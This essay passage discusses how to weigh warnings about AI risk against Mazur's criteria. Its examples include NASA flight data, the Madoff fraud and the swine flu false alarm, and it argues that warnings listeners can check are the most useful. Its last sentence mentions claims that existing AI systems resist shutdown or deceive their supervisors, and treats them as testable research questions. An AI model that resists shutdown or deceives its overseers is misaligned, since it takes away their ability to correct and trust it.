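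AI warnings get mixed results on Mazur's criteria. Some rest on published experiments by established research groups, while others are resignation posts and open letters. Nearly all now compete with many other alarms about AI. The criteria should change a listener's credence only a little, because researchers have not tested them on warnings about new technologies that might cause extinction.

The most useful feature of the vindicated cases may be that listeners could have checked the warning without trusting the person who gave it. NASA's managers could have plotted every flight, and the SEC could have checked whether Madoff's trades took place. Checking also helped with a false alarm. Before the swine flu vaccinations began, British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms, and an American study of monkeys also suggested that the disease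 was mild. But these examples are few, and their outcomes are already known. AI researchers can run similar checks on claims that existing systems resist shutdown or deceive their supervisors, but not yet on claims about what a superintelligent system would do.
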